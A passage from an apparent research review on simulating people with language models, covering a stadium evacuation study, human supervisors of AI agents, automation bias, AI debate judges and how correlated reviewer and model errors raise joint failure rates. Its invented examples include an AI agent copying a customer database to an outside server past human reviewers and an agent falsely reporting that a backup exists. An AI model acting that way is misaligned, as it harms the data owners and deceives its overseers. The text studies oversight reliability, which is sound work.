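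The officials were sceptical of an early simulation of rumours spreading online after a lockdown announcement, because they could not check it. They preferred the graduation ceremony, an annual event the researchers could watch. Mistakes in the early versions also prompted the officials to mention things they hadn't thought to say in interviews. When every simulated student walked at the same speed, one official asked about people with disabilities. Another pointed out that students would go looking for their families.

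The officials used the simulation in several ways:

- They showed recordings to volunteer coordinators in training, so that they could see where congestion was likely to form.
- They changed their standard procedures to distinguish between types of emergency, and revised the guidance on how coordinators should direct people during a localised threat.
- They began a formal review of whether to open an unused exit in the north-west corner of the stadium.

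The training recordings came from a version of the simulation with 3,000 people and no families. The researchers didn't see how much this left out until they watched the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of those attending were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seating as students looked for them. The recordings may still have helped volunteers picture the problem, but they could also have drawn their attention to the wrong places.

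After the researchers added families, the officials agreed that the simulated crowd left an ordinary ceremony much as the real one had, so they were willing to consider its results for severe weather and bomb threats. Li and colleagues call this a "trust bootstrap". It is an understandable start when nobody can stage a real emergency, but an ordinary exit doesn't test how people respond to fear or an urgent announcement. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they didn't test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

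The simulation's prediction about opening an exit is more credible than its prediction about moving the coordinators. In the severe-weather scenario, 80% of people left in 23% less time when the north-west exit was open. This result probably depends mostly on the stadium's layout, so it could be right even if the simulated conversations were unrealistic, provided real people would use the exit. Moving the coordinators made little difference, but that result depends on how readily people follow a coordinator's directions, which the ordinary ceremony tested only in calm conditions.

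### Are these agents too detailed to explain anything?

Critics object to the whole approach of building a model of society out of language models. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, argue that a model is useful because it leaves things out. Their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads:

*f*(*t*) = [*p* + *qF*(*t*)] × [1 − *F*(*t*)]

Here *F* is the share of people who already have the product, *f* is the rate at which others adopt it, *p* is the influence of advertising, and *q* is the influence of other people. Raising *q* makes the curve steeper.

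They then imagine replacing the equation with 100 characters who talk to one another. One conversation now has to represent a year of changing opinions. The modeller must cut small talk, tell the characters to reach a decision, give them a memory, and keep them in character while letting them change their minds. If the resulting curve is too steep, the modeller has to rewrite the prompts because there is no *q* to lower. Although the characters seem more human than simple rule-following agents, the simulation explains less.

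Larooij and Törnberg focus on validation, which means comparing a model with the real world. Rule-based simulations were already hard to validate because they have many adjustable parts and modellers often just assumed the rules. Language models add to the difficulty because nobody can say exactly why a given prompt produces a given reply, and the reply may differ on the next run. The models can also stereotype the groups they represent or repeat findings from their training data. Their behaviour can become erratic in situations unlike those in their training data, which is especially relevant to safety because emergencies are often unusual.

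Defenders of language-model simulations reply that rule-based agents can't handle communication. Li and colleagues point out that such agents can model a crowd squeezing through a gate, but struggle to model how people respond to a vague announcement or how someone torn between leaving and finding her family behaves. One official complained that even the team's discussion exercises assumed a "blank human" whom nobody knows anything about. The limitation is even clearer with phishing, because rule-based agents can't read the well-written emails that fool people.

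The Enron study provides some quantitative support for this. The full simulation reproduced short sequences of messages, such as an exchange of replies within a day, better than the statistical model did (an error of 0.27 compared with 0.33). But a neural network that predicts who contacts whom, without writing any emails, had an error of 0.28, so the advantage of using language was small on this measure.

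Zeng and colleagues still consider language models well suited to training, role play and other settings where conversations unfold in real time. Evacuations and phishing attacks take minutes or hours, so a simulation doesn't have to compress a year into one conversation, and modellers can deliberately vary the wording of an announcement. The objection is stronger for slow changes, such as office staff gradually getting used to approving commands without reading them.

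Both the stadium and the Enron simulations compromise by using rules or statistics for movement and timing, and a language model for communication. Zeng and colleagues warn that it is hard to justify any particular division between the two. One way to test the division is to remove the language model and see what changes. If the north-west exit still cuts the time by 23% when the simulated people can't read or speak, their conversations contributed nothing to that prediction.

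## Simulating the person who supervises an AI system

Many safety claims about AI depend on a person noticing when the system is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the EU's AI Act makes effective human oversight a main safeguard and expects overseers to watch for their own over-reliance on the system. An employee who approves an agent's commands is one such overseer. Real supervisors trust the system too much, lose concentration, approve out of habit, run short of time and lose the skills needed to spot faults. A simulated supervisor would have to fail in the same ways under similar conditions.

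### Trusting the system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of warnings, without adequate checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the employee follows bad advice, such as when she approves a deletion because the agent wrongly reports that a backup exists. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because nothing flagged it, such as when she doesn't read a command because a security scan shows no warning. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. A simulated employee who writes that she has doubts about a bad command and then approves it has therefore over-relied on the agent.

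People often make errors of commission. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans judged claims about COVID-19 before and after GPT-4o argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it. In 140 sessions, the participant began with the right answer and GPT-4o argued for the wrong one. Participants gave up the right answer in about half of these sessions.

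A language model can make errors of commission too, because the agent's message becomes part of its prompt and can change its reply. Errors of omission seem harder to simulate, since silence adds nothing to the prompt. But a small pilot in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found something similar to an error of omission. A DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in 30 pairs of functions, each made up of a flawed version and its repair. It judged ten pairs correctly on its own, but only five or six when it also had a checklist from a code-analysis program. After working through the checklist, it was more likely to declare the code safe.

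### Fading attention and habitual approval

People become more likely to make critical errors the longer they do a monotonous task, an effect that *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) calls the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth studied this effect in 1948 by having people watch a clock hand for occasional jumps. According to *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020), later work found that performance declined substantially on many tasks within sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. But many of these laboratory tasks are dull and undemanding, and it is unclear whether busy office workers decline in the same way.

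Habituation, unlike tiredness, occurs when an employee stops reading prompts because the earlier ones were harmless. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. The fall in refusals that Anthropic measured over a session could come from habituation or tiredness, because people have also been working longer by the time they see later prompts. A team would want to know which, since a break might restore a tired employee, while one who approves out of habit probably needs fewer prompts.

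*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the vigilance decrement as a matter of attention and physiology, with no obvious analogue in a language model. A model works only from its prompt, so unless the simulation program includes the time, the transcript is the same whether fifty approvals took ten minutes or a whole day.

The nearest equivalent is that models get worse during long runs. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) tracks this in models of up to 13 billion parameters, using signs such as falling attention to the original prompt. This decline could produce a curve like the human one, but it comes from losing track of instructions, so the simulated employee might forget that she works in accounts as easily as she overlooks a dangerous command.

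Habituation has a more plausible mechanism, because a transcript full of approvals can make another approval more likely, as repeated "Roger" replies did in the air traffic study. But the size of the effect depends on how the program stores the history. If it replaces fifty approvals with a one-line summary, most of the effect may disappear, even though the simulated employee is supposed to have had the same experience.

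### Time pressure and lost skill

Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may accept a system's output without checking it when a task demands more time or mental effort than they can spare. The closest equivalent to a deadline for a language model is a limit on how much it can reason before it answers.

Liu and Gao ran one DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning off, the model flagged 45% of flawed functions and about 27% of repaired ones. Turning reasoning on raised those rates to 78% and about 60%. Reasoning made the model more likely to flag both kinds of function, but no better at telling them apart. If a deadline makes people worse at telling flawed code from repaired code, switching off this model's reasoning would not reproduce that effect.

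Signal detection theory, a standard tool in vigilance research, separates sensitivity (how well someone tells danger from safety) from the criterion (how readily they raise an alarm). Measuring both requires harmless cases as well as dangerous ones. For example, an employee who refuses 14% of both dangerous and harmless commands shows no sensitivity to danger.

Operators lose skill over months or years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect. Some of the evidence they review is indirect, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. They also cite experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct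 if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are easier to observe, but they may reflect haste more than lost skill.

Approving commands doesn't change a model's parameters, so a simulated employee can't lose skill by doing it. The team would have to tell the model what she has forgotten, but the model would still know it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulating non-experts who guide an AI through planning a software product. The Claude and GPT-5 models tested could not play someone who answers "don't know" or "don't care".

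DeepSeek R1 was better at this. It matched human annotators' answers 67.7% of the time, while the annotators matched one another 72.2% of the time. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers scored R1 against answers on which the annotators had agreed, and those were presumably the easier ones.

### How people check an AI that is usually right

A simulated supervisor would have to match human data like those Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias*. Their participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, which is roughly what an employee knows about her company's agent.

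In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then answered it again. GPT-3.5's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always copying GPT-3.5's answer.

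A simulation could match the 71% and still misrepresent how people check an AI's answers. A simulated supervisor who copied the AI on a random 92% of questions, and chose the other answer on the rest, would be right 71% of the time, but on only 8% of the questions the AI got wrong. The real participants were right on 72 of these 192 questions, or about 38%. In 20 of those 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions or worked out the answer by combining its replies.

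Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly better than the others' 69%. But they did better on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, which are the ones a safety team would care about most.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. Average accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without.

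Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who could earn $15 for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what people already believe. The websites may also have supported some of GPT-4's wrong answers.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for participants who saw GPT-4's answer without the suggestions. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. The group is small, but this suggests that supervisors perform more alike when they see the same AI answer. Some similarity among simulated supervisors may therefore be realistic, as long as it shrinks when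 they work without the AI.

### Language models that check a tool's claims

In their main study, Liu and Gao tested whether language models accept false claims from a tool. As the models audited flawed and repaired functions, they received notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present. Others were false alarms that an existing check was missing or didn't protect the code. Eleven model configurations from four companies carried out 16,572 audits.

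False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One model, DeepSeek-chat, found 75% of flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. On repaired functions, false alarms raised its accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the check and found it. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. It could usually recognise a false assurance, but often didn't verify it. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

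To compare models, Liu and Gao calculated how far false notes moved verdicts towards what the notes claimed:

*A* = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true note)] − [P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true note)]

The first bracket covers flawed functions and the second covers repaired ones. A positive *A* means assurances were more persuasive than alarms. The average *A* was 0.16 across seven models not used to develop the measure, and six of them had positive values. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged most functions regardless of the claims in the notes.

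The remedies had mixed results. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised DeepSeek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, a gain that could be due to chance. Printing the source line next to the note didn't help, even when the line contradicted the note. The most successful remedy checked each claim in a separate call and then showed the auditing model which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised DeepSeek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, Qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

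These models resemble people with automation bias, a comparison Liu and Gao also make. But the models were not simulating people, and there are good reasons not to use one as a stand-in for an over-trusting employee.

Real employees remember earlier alarms, whereas the models began every audit afresh. Developers often cite false alarms as a reason for abandoning code-analysis tools, so an employee who has investigated twenty of them may ignore the next alarm. The models might therefore investigate an alarm that a real employee would dismiss.

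The same remedy may also work differently on people and on the models that simulate them. Liu and Gao cite human research in which people relied less on an AI if they made their own decision before seeing its recommendation. When DeepSeek-chat audited the code before seeing the notes, its accuracy under false assurances rose by only about five percentage points. The evidence about people isn't entirely consistent, since Recchia and colleagues' participants also answered first and still moved towards the AI's answer. Even so, a team that tested this remedy only on simulated employees could reject it when it would help real ones.

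A separate verification call has no close human equivalent either. The program can have the model check a claim without seeing its own earlier reasoning, but an employee who has just accepted the claim can't forget having done so.

### Simulated and human judges of the same debates

No published study seems to have compared simulated and real people approving the same agent actions. The closest comparisons involve AI debate, a proposed supervision method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them.

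Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about little-known science and technology. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. In the basic debate experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. The researchers also told model judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, to simulate supervisors with prior opinions. The table gives their accuracy before and after the same debates:

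| Simulated judge | All | Given a true belief | Given a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% → 51% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% → 53% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 54% → 61% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% → 54% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% → 60% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

A team that simulated its supervisors with Gemini 2.5 Pro would conclude that debate helps them, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it would conclude the opposite: that debate doesn't help. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which told judges to keep their assigned belief but revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may balance these instructions differently. Leaving out the assigned beliefs wouldn't solve the problem, because without them these models were right 85–93% of the time before any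 debate, so they couldn't stand in for non-experts.

Rahman and colleagues simulated individual judges by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19 and having it judge the same claims. After a debate, people were right 70% of the time, as was GPT-4o without these details. With them, GPT-4o was right 77–79% of the time, which made it more accurate than the people it was simulating.

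Without a persona, GPT-4o matched people's average accuracy almost exactly, but it gave the same answer as a given participant only 68% of the time. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of claims, so GPT-4o was only moderately good at predicting which claims a person would misjudge. Adding personas didn't help, as GPT-4o then agreed with participants 66% of the time.

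An older study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), found a difference in the opposite direction, with people more accurate than model judges in every version of the experiment. A team therefore can't assume that simulated supervisors will always be better, or always worse, than human ones.

Models sometimes agree with the average human judgment more closely than individual people do. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 people and OpenAI's o3 rate answers from AI assistants. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. This closeness to the average helps when a model is grading answers, but is less useful for simulating supervisors, who don't all judge like the average person. When o3 and the human raters disagreed, the researchers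 tended to side with o3 and suspected that the raters lacked knowledge or time. A simulation of human error would need to include those lapses. It may also need to be harsher, since *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that models often rated an AI agent more favourably than people did.

### One model as both the AI and its supervisor

In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o argued in the debates and also played the simulated judges. A safety team might likewise use one model for the agent and for the employee who approves its commands. If the model misjudges a command as the agent, it may well misjudge it again as the employee. For example, it might propose deleting a folder called "old" because it assumes nobody needs it, then approve the deletion as the employee for the same reason.

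A real employee might know that the folder contains this year's invoices even if the agent doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment, in which people assisted by a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone, and found signs that such differences in knowledge matter. Participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. An employee simulated with the agent's own model has much less independent knowledge, so the simulation could miss faults that a real employee would catch.

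The simulation could also be too optimistic. A model may understand the agent's terse technical messages better than an accountant would, partly because it would have written them in much the same way. So the team can't correct the result by assuming the error always goes in one direction.

Adding copies of one model to a panel of judges may not make the panel more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that after seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.

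The single-judge results don't clearly show that models from one family share blind spots. Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, when given beliefs in the same way, gained almost nothing either.

A team can check whether the agent and the simulated employee share blind spots by keeping the agent fixed and changing the model that plays the employee. If the proportion of faults caught changes substantially, the result depends on which models are paired. A stable proportion doesn't rule out a shared blind spot, because models trained on much of the same text may all miss the same faults. The team could also mix the agent's faulty commands with equally serious ones written by people, and have both simulated and real employees review them. If the simulated employees miss far more of the agent's faults than of the human-written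 ones, and the real employees don't, the agent and the simulated employees probably share a blind spot.

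## From individual errors to the probability of system failure

A simulation can get people's average error rate exactly right and still give the wrong probability that the whole system fails. A system with several checks usually fails only when several errors coincide, and the average error rate doesn't determine how often that happens.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A company's reviewers approve or refuse an AI agent's actions, and on average they miss a dangerous action 10% of the time. The agent tries to copy the customer database into a file and then send the file to an outside server. Each step needs approval, so the data leak only if the reviewers approve both.

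### One reviewer who checks twice

If every reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions and one reviewer checks both steps, the data leak with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now suppose that 80% of reviewers are careful and miss 2%, while the other 20% are careless and miss 42%. The average is still 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.10, but the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses both steps is

0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 0.0356

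This is more than three times as high, and the careless fifth of reviewers cause 99% of the leaks. In general, if *p* is a reviewer's own miss rate, and *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of *p* across reviewers, the chance of two misses is the average of *p*²:

E[*p*²] = *μ*² + *σ*²

Here *σ*² is 0.0256. If simulated reviewers had the right average but only 63% of the human standard deviation, as in one of the survey datasets described earlier, the simulation would give about 0.020 instead of 0.0356.

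If the company sent the second step to another reviewer, chosen at random, the probability of a leak would again be 0.01, however much reviewers differ, because the first reviewer's carelessness doesn't affect who gets the second step. Differences between people therefore matter most when the same person has repeated chances to make a dangerous error.

Shared conditions have the same effect as shared carelessness. Suppose all reviewers are equally good, but they miss 2% of dangerous actions on calm days and 42% on the one day in five that is frantic. If two reviewers check the two steps on the same day, the probability that both miss is 0.0356. A simulation that varied the reviewers' personalities but made every day calm would give 0.0004.

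Too little variation between reviewers can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that any single miss causes harm, and one reviewer sees ten dangerous actions in a year. If every reviewer misses 10% of them, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With the mix of careful and careless reviewers, it is 35%, because the careless ones account for most of the misses and a reviewer who misses four actions still counts as only one failure. A team has to know how errors combine in its system to tell which way too little variation biases the result.

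### Two reviewers who miss the same action

Suppose the company instead has two reviewers check every action, and a dangerous action goes ahead only if both miss it. Even if the reviewers never speak and work on different days, their misses may coincide because some actions are harder to recognise as dangerous. Suppose 80% of dangerous actions are obvious, and each reviewer misses 2% of these, while the other 20% are well disguised, and each reviewer misses 42% of those. The probability that both reviewers miss a dangerous action is then 0.0356.

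About 84% of the dangerous actions that get past the first reviewer are disguised, compared with 20% of all dangerous actions. The second reviewer therefore misses 35.6% of the actions that the first one missed, instead of 10%. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues describe the same problem in finding software faults in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They show that repeating one procedure doesn't give independent chances of success, and that assuming independence always makes the result too optimistic.

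A correlation *ρ* summarises how strongly the two reviewers' misses go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always miss the same actions). If each misses a share *μ*, then

P(both miss) = *μ*² + *ρμ*(1 − *μ*)

The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss if their errors are independent. The second is the covariance, since the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is *μ*(1 − *μ*). With the disguised actions, *ρ* is 0.0256/0.09, or about 0.28. At *ρ* = 0.5, the probability that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so the second reviewer prevents slightly less than half of the failures, instead of the nine-tenths that an independent reviewer would prevent.

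Nuclear engineers have used an equivalent formula for decades. THERP, the method that assigns standard error probabilities to the steps of a task, has five levels of dependence between one failure and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one expression, which moves the second error probability part of the way from its independent value to certainty. When both error rates are equal, that fraction is *ρ*. For reviewers who each miss 10%, the levels give:

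| THERP level | *ρ* | Second reviewer misses, if the first did | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

A 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, available from the NRC, calls complete independence between a worker and the person checking the work "most unusual". It tells analysts to assume more dependence when the two have similar training, status and responsibilities, and to choose the higher level when in doubt.

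The dependence levels have little evidence behind them. The handbook's developers picked values that gave believable answers, called them interim, and advised analysts to use real data wherever they had any. They had rejected an earlier scheme because its lowest level of dependence raised the joint probability too sharply. Yang and Park note that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades.

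Yang and Park's own first estimates, from student operators on a simplified reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100% of the way to certainty. These estimates are very rough, since each rests on one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed. Yang and Park also assumed that without dependence the second action would fail only once in 1,000 attempts, so their formula counts almost any later failure as dependence. The same student performed both actions, so a few weak students could produce much of the apparent dependence, as the careless reviewers do in the invented example.

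### Why the kind of error matters

The handbook draft illustrates dependence with the example of a person checking their own tax return. If they add up a column of figures again in the same direction, they may well repeat an arithmetic error. Adding the column in the other direction reduces the dependence, and waiting a day practically removes it. But if they misread an ambiguous instruction on the form, they will probably misread it the same way the next day.

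*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), which covers a later method, traces dependence to a wrong picture of the situation that persists from one action to the next. By this account, a mistake makes a later error more likely, but a slip or a lapse doesn't if the operator still understands the situation. New information can break the dependence, as can anything that makes people reassess the situation, including a shift change or a toilet break. A different crew or a long gap doesn't guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can share a wrong assumption.

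Whaley and Kelly also disagree with THERP about whether to assume dependence by default. THERP deals with single steps, such as turning a switch, and assumes dependence unless the analyst can justify leaving it out. For larger tasks, Whaley and Kelly want analysts to justify including it. Under the NRC's newer guidance, analysts work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the next task, then recalculate that task's error probability.

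Simulated reviewers can therefore match the error rate of real reviewers but give the wrong probability of joint failure, if they make a different kind of error. Suppose two real reviewers miss dangerous actions mostly because each occasionally presses the wrong key, and two simulated reviewers miss them because both believe that setup scripts are harmless. Each of the four could miss 10% of the dangerous actions. The real reviewers would seldom miss the same action, but the simulated ones would both miss every dangerous setup script.

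### Copies of one model as colleagues

Two simulated reviewers usually run on the same model, which can make the estimated chance that both miss a dangerous action too high or too low. If the model misses the same 10% of dangerous actions every time, both reviewers miss that 10%, and the second appears useless. If the model instead has the same 10% chance of missing each one, and the reviewers run separately, both miss only 1%. For real reviewers, the figure would fall between 1% and 10% if disguised actions fooled them 42% of the time.

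A team can test whether copies of its model share blind spots by showing each action to many copies. If the miss rate varies widely from action to action, they do. The correlation between the copies' misses, *ρ*, is the variance of those miss rates divided by *μ*(1 − *μ*), where *μ* is the mean miss rate.

Even different models often seem to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The vote result is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than the 87% figure, because the vote counts the worst models equally with the best.

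Better models don't solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more often between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. Running the two simulated reviewers on models from different companies should therefore help somewhat, but may help less with each new generation of models.

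*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. As a rough comparison, it gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. With these values of *ρ* in the invented example, the two simulated reviewers would miss the same 7.9% of dangerous actions, and the two real reviewers would miss the same 1.9–3.7%.

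The true gap could be smaller, because the human range comes from earlier research rather than from the same 568 questions. Forecasting errors also depend on unforeseeable events, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Missing a dangerous command is a different task from forecasting, so the 0.77 figure shows only that the correlation between models can be high.

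### No failures in 3,000 runs

Suppose the company improves its review screen and wants to claim that reviewers now miss fewer than one dangerous action in 1,000. The calculation that gave 299 trials for a limit of 1% has a simple shortcut. With no misses in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

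upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

A bound of 0.001 therefore requires about 3,000 trials. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise mistake a series of operations without complications for proof of safety.

The result is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a bound in further calculations to be cautious may backfire. For example, if the company tests one screen 3,000 times and another 300 times, with no misses on either, the bounds are 0.001 and 0.01. Treating these bounds as error rates would make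 the first screen look ten times as safe, when the only difference is the number of tests.

If the 3,000 trials are all runs of one model under one prompt, the bound applies only to that model's error rate under that prompt. Suppose the team instead tested one real reviewer from the original example 3,000 times. There is an 80% chance that she is one of the careful ones, and the team would then measure a miss rate of about 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.5% to 2.5%. That is a good estimate of her rate, but the workforce's rate is 10%, and testing her another 3,000 times would only narrow the interval around 2%. Running a model under a single role prompt is like testing this one reviewer, with the further problem that the model is not a member of the workforce.

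Lin (2025) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that treating separate runs of one prompt as different people exaggerates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. The runs may be independent draws from the model's possible answers, but they all share the same parameters and training. Runs within one session aren't independent even in that sense, because earlier answers become part of the prompt. Fifteen simulated working days with 200 approvals each may therefore contain much less information than 3,000 separate trials. Varying the role prompts helps only to the extent that the variations reproduce how real reviewers differ.

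Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate how quickly extra runs stop being informative. In their illustration, the human average is 0.4 and the simulated average is 0.6. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the human average, but by about 18 answers it has narrowed around 0.6 and excludes it.

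They then used questions with known human answers to find how many simulated answers a team could use before the intervals missed the human average too often. They converted this into the number of real people a model effectively represents. The best of eight models, GPT-4o, represented about 58 people on American opinion questions. On school maths questions, where the task was to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model represented around 20 people or fewer.

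If a simulated reviewer provided as much information as 58 people, 3,000 runs without a miss would support a bound of about 3/58, or 5%, instead of 0.1%. If it provided as much as 20 people, the bound would be 15%. This conversion is only illustrative, because Huang and colleagues tested older models and measured average answers instead of rare errors, which may well be harder to simulate.

### Comparing designs when simulated people almost never err

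Suppose a new warning halves the share of dangerous actions that real reviewers miss, from 10% to 5%. A trial with about 430 reviewers per design would have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. If simulated reviewers miss only 0.1% of dangerous actions, and the warning halves that rate too, a trial would need about 47,000 runs per design to have the same chance of detecting the effect. With 1,000 runs per design, a team would expect an average of one miss under the old design and 0.5 under the new one, and would probably conclude that the warning makes no difference.

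A floor effect occurs when the error rate is already so low that it cannot fall further. If simulated reviewers never miss an error, no number of runs can show a benefit. The reverse problem, a ceiling effect, occurs if they miss every error.

When simulated reviewers make very few errors, a test can also miss the harm a new design causes. A cluttered screen that doubled human misses from 10% to 20% might raise simulated misses from 0.1% to 0.2%, an increase that 1,000 runs would be unlikely to detect. Finding no difference is therefore informative only if the simulated reviewers made enough errors under the old design for a change to be detectable.

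The team could complete 47,000 simulated runs, but those runs might measure the wrong errors. If simulated reviewers understand every command, their few remaining misses may come from garbled output or a lost instruction. There is no reason to expect that a warning that helps tired people notice danger would reduce those misses.

Experiments with people can also produce too few errors to study. Yang and Park analysed data from students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator. A team could likewise use a weaker model or harder tasks to produce more errors, but it would then have to show that the warning affects these errors in the same way as errors made by the team's own reviewers.

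Dependence between reviewers' errors can change which safeguard is better. Suppose the company can afford either the warning, which lowers one reviewer's miss rate to 5%, or a second reviewer without the warning. Two reviewers let through a share of dangerous actions equal to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, so the second reviewer is the better choice if *ρ* is below about 0.44. With the disguised actions, real reviewers have a *ρ* of 0.28 and let 3.6% through. Simulated reviewers with the forecasting models' correlation of 0.77 would let 7.9% through. The team would therefore wrongly choose the warning, even though its simulation had the average miss rate and the effect of the warning exactly right.

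## Correcting simulations with human data and judging their credibility

A company can catch some of a simulation's mistakes by testing real people as well. Suppose the team can test approval prompts on 200 real employees, and can also run as many simulated employees as it likes. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe three ways to combine the two kinds of evidence:

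- Validate then simulate: the team checks that simulated employees respond to the current prompt as the 200 real ones do, then relies on simulated employees alone to judge new prompts.
- Simulate then validate: the team tries many prompts on simulated employees, then tests the most promising ones on the 200 people.
- Statistical calibration: simulated and real employees respond to some of the same cases, and the team uses the difference between them to correct the simulated results for a larger set of cases.

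### Why a match on one prompt doesn't carry over to the next

Researchers who validate simulations before using them usually cite matching averages, high correlations or convincing transcripts. Hullman and colleagues call this approach heuristic because it gives no guarantee about cases that nobody has tested on people. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they argue that simulated responses could simply replace human ones only if two conditions held.

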